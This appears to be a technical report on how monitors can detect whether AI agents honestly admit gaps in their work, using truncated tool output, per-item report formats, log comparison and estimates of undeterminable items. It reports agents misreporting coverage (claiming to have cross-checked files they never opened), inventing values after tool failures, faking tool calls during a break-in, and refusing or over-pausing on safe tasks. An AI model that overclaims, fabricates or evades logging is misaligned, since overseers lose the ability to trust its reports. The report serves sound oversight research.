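Before a monitor draws any conclusion about the agent, it has to establish whether the agent could have known about the gap. A gap is unknowable if nothing in the agent's context revealed it, ignored if the context contained a visible sign that the agent did not act on or report, and chosen if the agent knew the material was there and decided not to read it. The sentence "100 invoices checked, none unresolved" could follow from any of them:

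| What the tool returned | What the agent did | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 records, with no sign of more | Checked all 100 | Unknowable |
| 100 records and the line "showing 1–100 of 340" | Checked all 100 and stopped | Ignored |
| A list of all 340 invoices | Opened 100 of them | Chosen |

Only ignored and chosen gaps are evidence about the agent's honesty. Ignoring a sign of missing input may be an oversight, but it still makes the agent's silence less trustworthy. An unknowable gap is a fault in the surrounding software. If the company counted it as a missing admission, it would underestimate the agent's admission rate and might replace the agent without fixing the fault.

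*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a document search tool in a production system that inspected only the first 1,000,000 characters of each field. When it found no match, it returned the message "Searched the FULL text". An agent that then reported a clause as absent was repeating the tool's mistake and had no way of knowing it. A stronger model would not have helped. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that such a model can correct a misreading of an interface but cannot supply a fact that the interface omits.

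How often agents overlook a sign of missing input depends heavily on what the sign looks like. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that did not contain the value it needed. The model never invented a value or a false excuse when the tool reported an error, but it invented one or the other in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. When the result was cut off before the value, the rate was only 3.5%. That low rate probably doesn't carry over to the invoices. A model asked for one account balance can detect that the balance is missing, but nothing in a list of 100 invoices shows that another 240 were left out.

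In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found a similar pattern with six models on longer tasks. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible but wrong result, such as an altered number or a list with one item removed. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had changed nothing, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they noticed the fault. Telling the agents in the prompt to check each result made no difference.

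A more structured request may work better. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman had Claude Haiku 4.5 plan for hazards, including dropped sources and partial coverage, before preparing a dataset. The share of hazards it pointed out rose from about 0.74 to 0.90.

In the Windsurf tests, agents chose to skip some content and sometimes ignored notices that other content had been hidden. The page-fetching tool first returned an index of a page's chunks, and the agent then decided which to open. Agents tended to read everything when there were 14 chunks or fewer and to sample when there were 50 or more. Some opened three of 33 chunks and reported no truncation, which was accurate for those three chunks but misleading about the page. As with the skipped files in OverclaimBench, these agents knew there was more to read. The tool also hid the middle of large chunks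 and left a notice giving the number of bytes removed, but agents mentioned these notices only some of the time.

One version of the test also asked agents to save the page to a file. In 20 of 66 runs, the agent claimed to have read every chunk, and in 17 of those it saved a file successfully. The test gives direct reason to doubt only the other three claims, and in those runs the agent may have read the page but failed to save it. A saved file is also weak evidence that the agent read the whole page. In one run, Claude Opus fetched all 53 chunks of a page of about 256 KB but saved about 7.4 KB.

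In borderline cases, a careful reader might have suspected a loss without knowing its size. Exactly 100 records is a suspiciously round number, and every result that Sehgal and colleagues' harness cut was malformed. A round number alone is weak evidence, so a sensible rule is to call a gap ignored only if the text that reached the agent contained an explicit sign, such as a notice, a total, a link to the next page or a record that breaks off in the middle.

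The software may also instruct the agent not to mention that its input was cut. In *Truncating warnings*, a thread on Google's AI developer forum, a model quoted a hidden notice that its conversation had been shortened, followed by an instruction not to mention it. The model could have made up both the notice and the instruction.

Without a record of what the model received, people can easily misplace the blame for skipped input. On the same forum, SalilSane complained in *Gemini 3 Pro does not go through the entire input file provided* that the model had read only the first ten and last three of 30 sections in a file, and wondered whether it was lazy. It may have been, but software that removed the middle of the file would leave the same pattern. Sehgal and colleagues found that smolagents, a framework for building agents, deletes the middle of any tool output over 20,000 characters.

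An ordinary log may not show whether a tool's output was cut off, because it often records only what was delivered, not what the tool produced. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), researchers tried to test the effect of a 30,000-byte cap on tool output, but their logs had kept only 2,000-character previews, so they could not tell whether the cap had ever cut anything. A useful log records the length of each result before and after the harness shortens it, along with the exact text the model received.

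### Repairs

The first fix is to return a total with every result, as in "100 of 340", so the agent can tell that results are missing and fetch the rest. If it doesn't, the monitor can see in the log that the agent had the total and ignored the gap. Totals reveal results left out by page limits and capped searches, but not text lost inside a record. The total also has to come from the source. In the RTK case, counting the lines of the shortened output gave 50 again, and only a separate count by the version-control program gave 252.

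Any software that shortens a result should mark the cut in the text the model receives. The documentation for ToolRegistry's *result management* shows a shortened result that includes the number of omitted items (198) and characters (2,970). The library can also store the full text for the agent to page through.

Markers work better when they explain how to recover the missing material. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, found 518 marked cuts in 600 runs by coding agents. The agent's next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time when the marker included advice, such as narrowing the search, and 44.0% of the time when it did not, though only 50 markers lacked advice. Kumar and Pandey did not check whether the agents recovered the right content. These agents still seem more active in seeking missing material than the ones in Petrova and colleagues' logs, perhaps because that study counted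 explicit requests for the next part and not narrower searches. The advice also has to suit the agent. For example, the system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) only suggests handing a long output to a subagent if the agent can launch one.

Compaction needs a marker too, because an agent that doesn't know what the harness removed has little reason to look for it, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) observes. The coding agent Pi opens every compacted context with a notice that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. A harness can also check the summary for missing information, but of the coding agents surveyed in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), only Gemini CLI did.

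Software can mark only the cuts it detects. A wrapper cannot mark records that the database never sent, and a text extractor may not detect that it has skipped a scan. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, 2026) offers a partial remedy. In a simulated retail service, incomplete results stood out when Xu measured the probability a model assigned to the returned text. For write operations, CLI Agent Spec recommends comparing the value sent with the value returned, which would have caught the shortened invoice note.

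According to a user's bug report, *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, the Cursor coding agent cut command output at 20,000 characters but saved a full copy only from 40,000. When the output was between those lengths, everything past the first 20,000 characters was lost. Saving the full output does not guarantee that the agent will use it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator whose report either appeared in their context or had to be looked up in a file. They computed the correct value about as often in both cases, but gave it as their answer less often when they had to look up the report.

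The third repair is to compare the items that went in with the items that came out. The company exports the 340 invoice numbers directly from the accounting system, then matches them against the numbers in the tool results and in the agent's report. If only 100 reached the agent, the software is at fault. If all 340 reached it and 100 appear in the report, the agent skipped the rest or something such as compaction or an output cap removed them later. Matching individual numbers is safer than comparing totals, because a duplicate can hide a missing invoice. This check catches missing items whatever the cause, but it misses a missing page inside an invoice, or an agent that lists all 340 and marks the ones it never read "matched".

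A known phrase near the end of a long input can reveal some losses within a file. Before the run, a tester can add a distinctive sentence to the last page of a test copy of a contract, and afterward search for it in the text the model received. If the sentence is missing, a character cap or a failed extraction probably removed it. A typed phrase won't reveal that the file reader skipped a scanned page, so testing scans requires a phrase inside the image. A phrase at the end also survives truncation that removes the middle of the text, as in smolagents, so long files need a phrase in the middle too. Finding every phrase shows that those parts of the file reached the model, but not that the agent took them into account.

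## Having the agent report gaps in a form that can be counted

Most agents report on their work in a few paragraphs of prose, where a real admission can look much like a harmless caveat. Smyth and colleagues published excerpts from OverclaimBench reports alongside what each agent had read. Three of them show the problem:

- GPT-5.6-luna listed database migrations and runtime settings as "unavailable". It had read every line of its 100 files, and the unavailable material was never part of the job.
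- Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" against the minutes of a seminar. It had opened 21 of them.
- Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read about 100 files in full and covered the other 120 or so with targeted searches. No text from 54 files had reached it, and all 54 were in the groups it said it had only searched.

A program that counted words such as "unavailable" would find an admission in the first report, which had no gap, and miss the admission in the third.

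Totals also depend on what the reader is looking for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports from SWE-chat (37%), counting any claim that went beyond the records, however minor. Zhang's judge found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions from the same collection. The paper also tested how well GPT-6 Astra could find such claims. Given a list of error types and a procedure to follow, it scored 93% on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight, about 13 points higher than when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

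### A rule for counting admissions in prose

A monitor that has to work with prose can count a sentence as an admission if it meets two conditions:

1. It names or counts specific parts of the assigned work.
2. It states that the agent did not read those parts, did not finish them or could not settle them.

| Sentence in the report | Admission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Some details may vary." | No | It names no part of the work |
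| "Scan quality was poor in places." | No | It doesn't say where, or whether the agent could read the text |
| "I did not read pages 40 to 62 of contract 31." | Yes | A supervisor can open page 40 |
| "I read 34 of the 40 contracts." | Yes | It implies six unread contracts |
| "The notice period in contract 12 is probably 30 days." | No | It is a hedged answer |
| "I did not have the supplier's accounts." | No | Nobody assigned the accounts |

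This rule is stricter than the one in OverclaimBench, where any disclosure of incomplete coverage was enough. The monitor should count items rather than sentences, because a single sentence such as "I did not read contracts 35 to 40" covers 30 of the 200 contract fields. Before anyone relies on the totals, two people should code the same few dozen reports and clarify the rule wherever they disagree.

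### The report format

It is easier to have the agent report each item separately. In the contract example, each of the 200 fields gets a row with four entries:

- **Item identifier:** the contract and field, copied from a list that the company supplies.
- **Outcome:** answered (with the value), absent, cannot determine, or not attempted.
- **Reason code:** required for the last two outcomes, such as illegible, conflicting, missing document, not opened or refused.
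- **Evidence location:** the page and clause that support an answer, the pages searched for an absent clause, or the place where the agent got stuck.

Two completed rows might look like this:

| Item | Outcome | Reason code | Evidence location |
|---|---|---|---|
| C07, liability cap | Answered: €250,000 | – | Page 9, clause 14.2 |
| C12, notice period | Cannot determine | Illegible | Page 7, clause 11 |

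Software then adds up the rows and compares the total with the number of items assigned:

| Answered | Absent | Cannot determine | Not attempted | Total | Assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 19 | 8 | 0 | 195 | 200 |

This report fails the check. Matching the identifiers shows that all five rows for contract 37 are missing, so the supervisor knows where to look.

The company has to fix the list before the run, because 195 rows look complete to anyone who doesn't know there should be 200. In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested this principle on simulated sales between AI agents. They committed to a signed list of 30 assignments before the first sale. When they withheld one final record, their checking program reported that coverage was inconclusive. When they kept all the records but withheld the private evidence behind them, coverage passed but the economic results became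 inconclusive. A contract report should likewise distinguish missing rows from rows without evidence.

A missing row also differs from a blank one. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting structured data from documents, distinguishes between a value, an explicit "null" and a field missing from the output. An unrelated 2026 benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, scores a missing field and an explicit null the same. That may be reasonable for grading extraction, but in the contract report it would count an overlooked contract as five blank fields.

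### Absent, cannot determine and refused

"Absent" means that the contract lacks the clause, while "cannot determine" means that the available evidence doesn't settle whether the clause is there. Suppose the agent finds a liability cap in 28 of the 40 contracts, marks it absent in eight and can't determine it in four. The share of contracts with a cap is then between 70% and 80%, provided the other 36 entries are correct. If the agent had marked those four absent as well, the company would see a single figure of 70% and might believe that 12 suppliers had unlimited liability. *AgentEval* (2026) uses the same calculation to report agents' success rates when some results remain unresolved.

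An agent also needs more evidence before it reports something as "absent". *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes a tool that checks claims about code, such as "nothing calls this function". If the tool finds no call, it returns "not established", because its index misses some kinds of call. *No Results Is Not Absence* (2026) similarly proposes that a customer service agent should not tell a customer that no refund is on file unless it has searched the authoritative records with permission to see refunds. These are engineers' design rules, and neither source measures how many errors they prevent.

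For the contracts, software can reject an "absent" row unless the log shows that every page, including any annex, reached the agent. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that checks the work of agents operating computers, similarly marks a requirement unmet only when separate checks agree, and unknown when the evidence doesn't settle it. It never marks a requirement met solely because the agent says it finished.

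The format records a refusal on policy grounds as "not attempted" with the reason code "refused", and the monitor counts it separately from "cannot determine". Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refused the code reviews in OverclaimBench because of its security safeguards, although the files were available and legible. If the company counted refusals as "cannot determine", a batch with ten refusals could reach its expected count of admissions while the agent guessed at every illegible field. A refused task may also need another model or a human reviewer, whereas an illegible field needs a better scan.

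### Comparing the report with the log

The agent fills in all of these rows itself, so the monitor needs an independent measure of how much of each contract the agent read. It can use the OverclaimBench method, which searches the tool results for lines unique to each file. The monitor can then calculate what share of each contract's unique lines appears in the results and compare that share with the agent's rows for the contract. Some tools store subagent logs separately, so the monitor has to merge the logs before searching them.

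Many contracts come from the same template, so their unique lines may contain little more than names, dates and prices. A single search for a supplier's name could then make an unread contract count as touched. Smyth and colleagues excluded files that had no unique lines. For contracts, it is safer to have the file reader record which pages it returned. This also works for scans, where garbled text may not match any line in a clean copy.

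With invented figures from another run, the comparison might look like this:

| Contract | Agent's rows | Pages in the log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| C07 | 5 answered | 12 of 12 | Consistent |
| C31 | 3 answered, 2 absent | 39 of 62 | "Absent" is unsupported |
| C36 | 5 not attempted | 0 of 9 | The agent admitted the gap |
| C39 | 5 answered | 0 of 14 | Overclaim |

This method can catch even an agent that never admits a gap, as long as the agent can't alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The harness should therefore write the log somewhere the agent can't reach.

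### Linking claims to evidence

An evidence location ties one answer to one page, but a conclusion in a longer task may depend on dozens of steps. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside an agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups these records into steps and links them. For example, a command "uses" a data file and "produces" a table, which "supports" a claim in the final report. A reviewer can trace the claim back to the original records. The agent does not have to describe its own work, because the links come from the session log.

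Kim and colleagues demonstrated it on two sessions. In one, an agent added a function to a software library and reported one passing test run in its final status. The links showed that the agent had tested the main behaviour first, then noticed a problem with missing inputs, fixed it and tested the fix separately, so a reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

The researchers did not measure whether reviewers found more errors or worked faster with the tool. The model can create wrong links, so the tool keeps the original records available for checking. A monitor would want to count claims with no supporting evidence, but the researchers leave highlighting those claims to future work.

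Judging automatically whether evidence supports a claim is also difficult. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested an agent on 2,335 claims from fact-checking datasets. The agent chose the right relation between claim and evidence 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims whose evidence was missing, mixed or contradictory (89%), but also 295 of the 900 supported claims (33%). If it performed similarly on contracts, it could catch most badly supported entries, but somebody would have to recheck about a third of the well-supported ones.

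### Subagents that explain why they abstained

When one agent delegates work to others, their admissions of gaps have to reach the agent that writes the final report. In OverclaimBench, admissions became much rarer when agents had to use subagents. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained subagents at the e-commerce company Shopify to return a category and a reason whenever they could not handle a request. The coordinating agent could then ask the user a question, try another subagent or explain the limitation.

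The four categories are an ambiguous request, insufficient input, a missing capability and a request sent to the wrong subagent. In one example, a merchant asked for male customers aged 30 to 50. The original subagent had no filters for sex or age, so it searched for customer tags containing "male" and "30-50 years old". The assistant then told the merchant it had found no such customers. The trained subagent instead reported that the filters were unavailable. In the contract report's terms, this replaced a false "absent" with a "cannot determine".

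To build the training data, the researchers had people label 1,202 requests, then used those labels to refine the instructions for four model judges. A new example counted as an abstention only if all four judges agreed on the category. The final training set had 13,853 examples, including 1,086 abstentions.

The share of requests handled correctly rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from the subagent that selects groups of customers, where about 24% of requests called for abstention, compared with fewer than 2% for the other subagent, which analyses sales. Describing the categories in the prompt without training raised the overall share only to 70.5%, so a new report format alone may not produce honest admissions.

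Experts also reviewed 2,000 requests from real use. When the trained subagents abstained, they were right 93% of the time, but they abstained in only 70% of the cases where they should have. For every 100 requests that called for abstention, the coordinator would receive about 75 abstentions, of which 70 would be correct. A monitor that flagged any count below 100 would raise a flag even when the subagents were working as well as they did in the test.

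### Pausing before an action

Reporting a gap in the final report is too late if the agent has already acted on a guess. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed without the necessary information, evidence or permission. They trace it partly to benchmarks. In AgentBench's database tasks, for example, grading depends only on the final state of the table, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked.

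The proposed remedy is "informed abstention", in which the agent pauses before an action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to obtain it. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why. If it can't confirm that an earlier action worked, it should make one limited check, then hand the matter to a person if it is still unsure. If it lacks permission, it should state exactly what it intends to do and ask for approval. Each pause creates a record of the blocked tool, the missing condition, the recovery step and the result, so a monitor can count pauses without interpreting prose.

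The researchers tested this on seven models in 144 simulated scenarios from human resources and computer operations. In 120 scenarios the agent should have paused, and in 24 it had everything it needed. They compared agents with no special instructions, agents whose prompt told them when to pause, and agents with software that checked each tool call before it ran. The table gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, followed by the share of safe tasks completed, for four of the models:

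| Model | No instructions | Prompt only | Software check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |

The prompt made GPT-4o so cautious that it completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, while the software check improved both of the model's original scores. Each safe task changes the safe-task score by about four percentage points. The researchers also generated all the scenarios from 24 examples, so the test covers less variety than a reader might expect from the total.

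Software can detect an empty field or a missing approval, but not that an agent guessed "30 days" from a smudged page. In the contract task, it could reject an "answered" row that has no evidence location and require the agent to add one or change the outcome. That would catch careless omissions, though an agent could still cite a page that doesn't support its answer.

### Costs of the format

Structured reports are long. At 60 tokens a row, the contract report would take 12,000 tokens, and a report on 600 items would exceed the 32,000-token output cap that OpenCode hit in some trials. The agent should therefore save its rows to a file after each contract, which also protects them from later compaction. Software can fill in the identifiers and page counts with little overhead. In Zhu and Chang's test, creating the records added 0.021% to the models' running time, and each transaction took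 9.9 KB of storage.

Agents may also fill in fields without checking that the entries are true. A reason code that is "illegible" on every row is no more informative than a status field that is always "success". *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) found that many models invent an answer when a form requires one, and that some do so even when the form offers "insufficient evidence" as an option.

Requiring a minimum number of entries can make this worse. *Padding to k* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on extracting lists from documents. On documents that a model had handled perfectly without a minimum, adding one led the model to pad about 35% of its lists. Most of the padding was real text from the document, so checking that the quoted words exist would not have caught it. If the contract form required three evidence locations for every answer, the agent might pad its answer with two irrelevant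 clauses, giving the supervisor more to read but no better evidence.

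## Estimating how many items a task leaves undetermined

To judge an agent's count of unresolved fields, the company first needs the undeterminable share, the fraction of fields that a careful worker with the same inputs could not settle. Eight unresolved fields may be too many for 200 fields from clean typed contracts, but are probably far too few for a box of old faxes. The share depends on the task and its documents, not on how readily the agent reports a gap.

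Even among human workers, someone given evidence that is hard to judge can easily be mistaken for someone who is too cautious. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into the ordinary work of its firearms examiners, who compare fired bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reported that one examiner reached an inconclusive result in 50 of 62 comparisons (81%) and another in 18 of 79 (23%). Part of this gap comes from the type of evidence. Nearly all of the first examiner's comparisons involved bullets, while most of the second's involved cartridge cases, and across the laboratory 61.8% of bullet comparisons were inconclusive, compared with 21.5% for cartridge cases. At those average rates, the two examiners' mixes of evidence would give 59% and 36% inconclusive results. The rest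 of the gap may also come from the evidence, since the first examiner's comparisons came from only two cases.

The company has to settle two details of the definition before anyone starts counting. The first is what "the same inputs" covers. A labeller isn't allowed to phone the supplier if the agent can't. If the agent receives only text extracted from a scan, the labeller should work from the same text. Labelling the fields again from the page images would show how many the extraction software had made impossible to determine.

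The estimate also depends on how sure a worker must be before a field counts as settled. If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, Chow's rule requires 90% confidence, so a smudged date that the worker is 80% sure of counts as undeterminable. If an error is only three times as bad, the same date counts as settled.

### When experts disagree

Careful workers often disagree about which items cannot be determined. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains this with two thresholds. An examiner who may answer "inconclusive" declares a match when the similarity between two items is above an upper threshold, declares a non-match when it is below a lower one, and answers "inconclusive" when it is in between. Two examiners can see the same marks and reach different answers because they set their thresholds differently.

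Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, had two people classify 100 replies from Grok, the AI assistant on X, to users who had asked whether a post was true. The coders sorted the replies into true, false, mixed and declined, and agreed on 84% of them. Among the 72 replies that both coders classified as true or false, they agreed on 99%. Most of their disagreements were therefore about whether Grok had given a true-or-false answer at all.

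The gap can be much wider between teams. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has its reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (Armijo-Olivo, Ospina et al., 2014), a second team rated 108 physical therapy trials without seeing Cochrane's ratings. Cochrane's reviewers had rated 33 of the trials unclear overall, and the second team rated 74 unclear. Agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In 45 trials, Cochrane's reviewers chose "high" and the second team chose "unclear", much as one person might mark a clause "absent" and another "cannot determine".

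Kappa within the second team was 0.55. Its members had written decision rules and practised on ten other trials, which Armijo-Olivo and colleagues think helped. The company should do the same, with rules such as "a clause that refers to a missing annex is undeterminable unless the main text states the value". The labellers must also work separately. In *The Ergogenic Effect of Caffeine in Rodents*, a review of animal studies, two early attempts at duplicate ratings produced identical tables for every reviewer, so they measured copying rather than agreement. When the reviewers worked separately, two of them agreed well (kappa 0.74), but each agreed only slightly with the third (0.10), who had applied a more permissive threshold throughout.

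Suppose two labellers check 300 contract fields. They agree that 18 are undeterminable and disagree about another 14. The undeterminable share is between 6% (18 fields) and 10.7% (32 fields). A senior colleague reviews the 14 disputed fields under the written rules and judges six to be undeterminable, which gives 24 fields, or 8%. The company should keep the range as well as the final figure. *NewsBench (2026)*, a test of AI-written news, also has its most senior experts decide the final labels, because its experts agreed only moderately.

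Dropping the disputed fields would be a mistake, since they are the most likely to be undeterminable. *AVeriTeC (2023)*, a collection of fact-checked claims, sent a claim back for a second round of work if two annotators reached different verdicts, and discarded it if they still disagreed. That gives cleaner training data but probably understates the share of claims with insufficient evidence.

A senior colleague's decision also doesn't prove what the contract says. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, review a proposal to have expert panels decide which comparisons deserve an "inconclusive" and to count departures from the panel as errors. They object that this confuses agreement between examiners with the ability to tell matches from non-matches. They separate whether the examiner followed the method from how well the method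 works. For the contracts, the senior colleague can judge only whether the method was followed. Even if the supplier later produces a clean original showing a 60-day notice period, "cannot determine" was still the right label for the smudged scan.

Labellers agree even less about why an item is undeterminable. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency (2026)*, two annotators checked 250 scientific claims against candidate evidence and chose the same label for 94.4% of them. In the 215 cases where both chose "not enough information", they agreed on the type of insufficiency in only 54.9%. The company can therefore trust an estimate of the total number of undeterminable items more than separate estimates for "illegible" and "conflicting".

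### Labelling a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the share of undeterminable items is to label a random sample by hand. Suppose a company's archive holds 3,000 contracts, or 15,000 fields, and the agent processes 40 contracts at a time. The company draws 300 fields at random, and its labellers find that 24 are undeterminable, so the estimated share is 24/300 = 8%.

The uncertainty from sampling follows from a standard formula, the Wilson interval. With *p* = 0.08, *n* = 300 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

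(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which gives 5.4% to 11.6%. In a batch of 200 fields, the company should therefore expect about 16 undeterminable ones on average, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 23. The Clopper–Pearson method, which is more conservative, gives 5.2% to 11.7%. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use that method to set upper limits on a model's error rate from labelled examples. Their guarantee holds only if the labelled examples and the future ones come from the same population. The same is true here, so a sample from the tidiest filing cabinet would give a precise answer about the wrong contracts.

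The formula also assumes that the fields are independent, but one bad scan can spoil every field in a contract. Labeling all five fields in each of 60 contracts saves time opening contracts, but it gives a less precise estimate than labeling 300 independent fields. If the correlation between fields in the same contract is 0.3, the 300 fields carry only as much information as 300/(1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 136 independent ones, and the interval widens to 4.5%–13.8%.

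At six minutes a field, two labellers would need 60 hours between them, and halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many fields. Labellers can also make the same mistake as the agent and guess. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a 2023 firearms test in which many examiners wrongly declared matches. Some later explained that they had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed. Scurich and Albright also warn that a second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion tends to reinforce any errors in it, so the labellers should not see the agent's answers.

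Having the same people relabel some fields after a few months is worthwhile. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated roughly 90% of their decisions, and most of the definite conclusions they changed became inconclusive.

### Splitting by document type

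A single figure of 8% can be badly wrong for a particular batch. Suppose the 300 labelled fields break down as follows:

| Contract type | Fields labelled | Undeterminable | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, no amendments | 180 | 4 | 2.2% | 0.9%–5.6% |
| Scanned | 80 | 12 | 15.0% | 8.8%–24.4% |
| Typed, with amendments | 30 | 5 | 16.7% | 7.3%–33.6% |
| Handwritten | 10 | 3 | 30.0% | 10.8%–60.3% |
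| All | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 5.4%–11.6% |

A batch with 36 plain typed contracts and four scanned ones should contain about seven undeterminable fields (180 × 2.2% + 20 × 15%). A batch with ten plain typed contracts and 30 scanned ones should contain about 24. A monitor that used the overall figure would expect 16 in both. It would suspect an agent that correctly reported seven in the first batch, and would miss the shortfall if an agent reported only 16 in the second.

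The handwritten group is too small to use alone. Salem and colleagues faced this problem when they set separate confidence thresholds for different types of question. They arranged the types in a hierarchy and, for any group with fewer than 30 labelled examples, used the threshold of the broader group above it. For the contracts, the company could combine handwritten and scanned documents into a "paper" group, with 15 undeterminable fields out of 90 (16.7%), and apply that figure to both.

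Alternatively, the company can give the small group's own data some weight. It can add, say, 30 imaginary fields to the ten handwritten ones, with the same undeterminable share as the average paper document. Five of the 30 would be undeterminable, so the estimate becomes (3 + 5)/(10 + 30) = 20%. The choice of 30 is a judgment about how similar the groups are, and it matters less as the company labels more real fields. The company could also label extra handwritten contracts, as long as it weights each group by its actual size when calculating the overall share.

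Splitting by field may also help, because some answers are harder to establish than others. In the Houston tests, examiners reached no conclusion in 31% of comparisons when the same gun had fired both items, but in 74% when the guns were different. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, also found more inconclusive decisions when the sources differed. Contract fields whose true answer is "absent" may likewise be harder to settle, so a price-adjustment clause that few suppliers use could be undeterminable more often than the renewal date.

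### Cheaper estimates

If people did the same task before the agent took over, their records provide an estimate with little extra work. But the records probably understate the share of undetermined items, because workers under time pressure guess and clerks may have phoned suppliers to fill gaps. In *VISTA (2025)*, new annotators relabelled dialogue turns from older datasets. In 86.7% of the cases where the labels differed, the original annotators had marked a turn as verifiable and the new ones judged it unverifiable. The unverifiable category was broader than "cannot determine", since it included opinions and contradicted claims, but the result shows that old labels can be biased in one direction. Relabelling about 50 old contracts would reveal the direction of any bias in the company's records.

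Running several agents on the same fields is also cheap. If two agents worked independently and never abstained without cause, the company could estimate the total number of undetermined fields from the overlap between their lists. Suppose one agent leaves 15 of the 300 fields open, another leaves 12 open, and ten fields are on both lists. The second agent found two-thirds of the first agent's fields, so its 12 should be about two-thirds of the total, giving an estimate of 18. But the labellers found 24. The agents may share a blind spot, such as entering "30 days" for any smudged notice period, which keeps those fields off both lists. Shared blind spots increase agreement and lower the estimate, so close agreement can be misleading. Using models from different developers may reduce the problem, but models trained on similar text could still make the same guess.

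Needless abstentions distort the result in the other direction. *The Wisdom of the Loudest (2026)* applied two automatic checkers to 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%, with 8.7% flagged by both and 31.1% by at least one. According to the study, these numbers alone are not enough to establish the true rate. Both checkers found the highest rate in finance, so such tools may be better at ranking types of document than at estimating how many items are undeterminable. Two systems may also agree little on which items to leave open. In Wack and Warren's study, a model from Perplexity, an AI search company, could settle the main claim in 167 of 200 posts on which Grok had given a mixed verdict.

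Agents can still help the labellers find their own mistakes. In *NewsBench*, senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that experts had accepted and an AI judge had rejected. They found that 60% of these rejections were either correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. The company could have people recheck the fields where its agents and labellers disagree.

The fourth method is to measure faults in the input. Without relying on the agent, software can count unreadable pages and references to missing annexes in every batch. These counts must be converted into an estimate of undeterminable fields, because an unreadable page may contain none of the five fields. Suppose 60 of the 300 labelled fields come from contracts with a detected fault, and 15 of those are undeterminable (25%), compared with nine of the other 240 (3.75%). A new batch with 20 fields from faulty contracts should then have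 about 12 undeterminable fields, and one with 100 should have about 29. The conversion rates come from hand-labelled data, so this method can extend the random sample but not replace it. The software may also miss conflicts between two legible clauses.

### How often people leave items open

Published figures from other fields show that human workers often can't settle an item, but the shares vary widely. In *AVeriTeC*, the verdict was "not enough evidence" for 9.2%, 7.0% and 6.2% of claims in its three parts. The claims came from articles by professional fact-checkers, who tend to choose claims they can show to be false. When a second set of annotators reworked 100 claims, agreement on the verdicts was substantial (kappa 0.62, in a version suited to uneven categories). In *Decide less, communicate more (2025)*, five experts each tried to check five medical claims against research abstracts,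 and 20 of the 25 judgments were that no relevant abstract existed. All five experts chose that label for three claims but split on the other two.

"Unclear" is a common rating in medical evidence reviews. Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of the CONSORT statement*, found that 39% of 6,471 ratings from 64 Cochrane reviews were "unclear". The share was 24% for whether patients and staff knew who got which treatment, and 61% for whether the people enrolling patients could have predicted each patient's treatment. *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias* reports a similar pattern in 4,715 trials, where the "unclear" shares for the same two questions were 37% and 63%.

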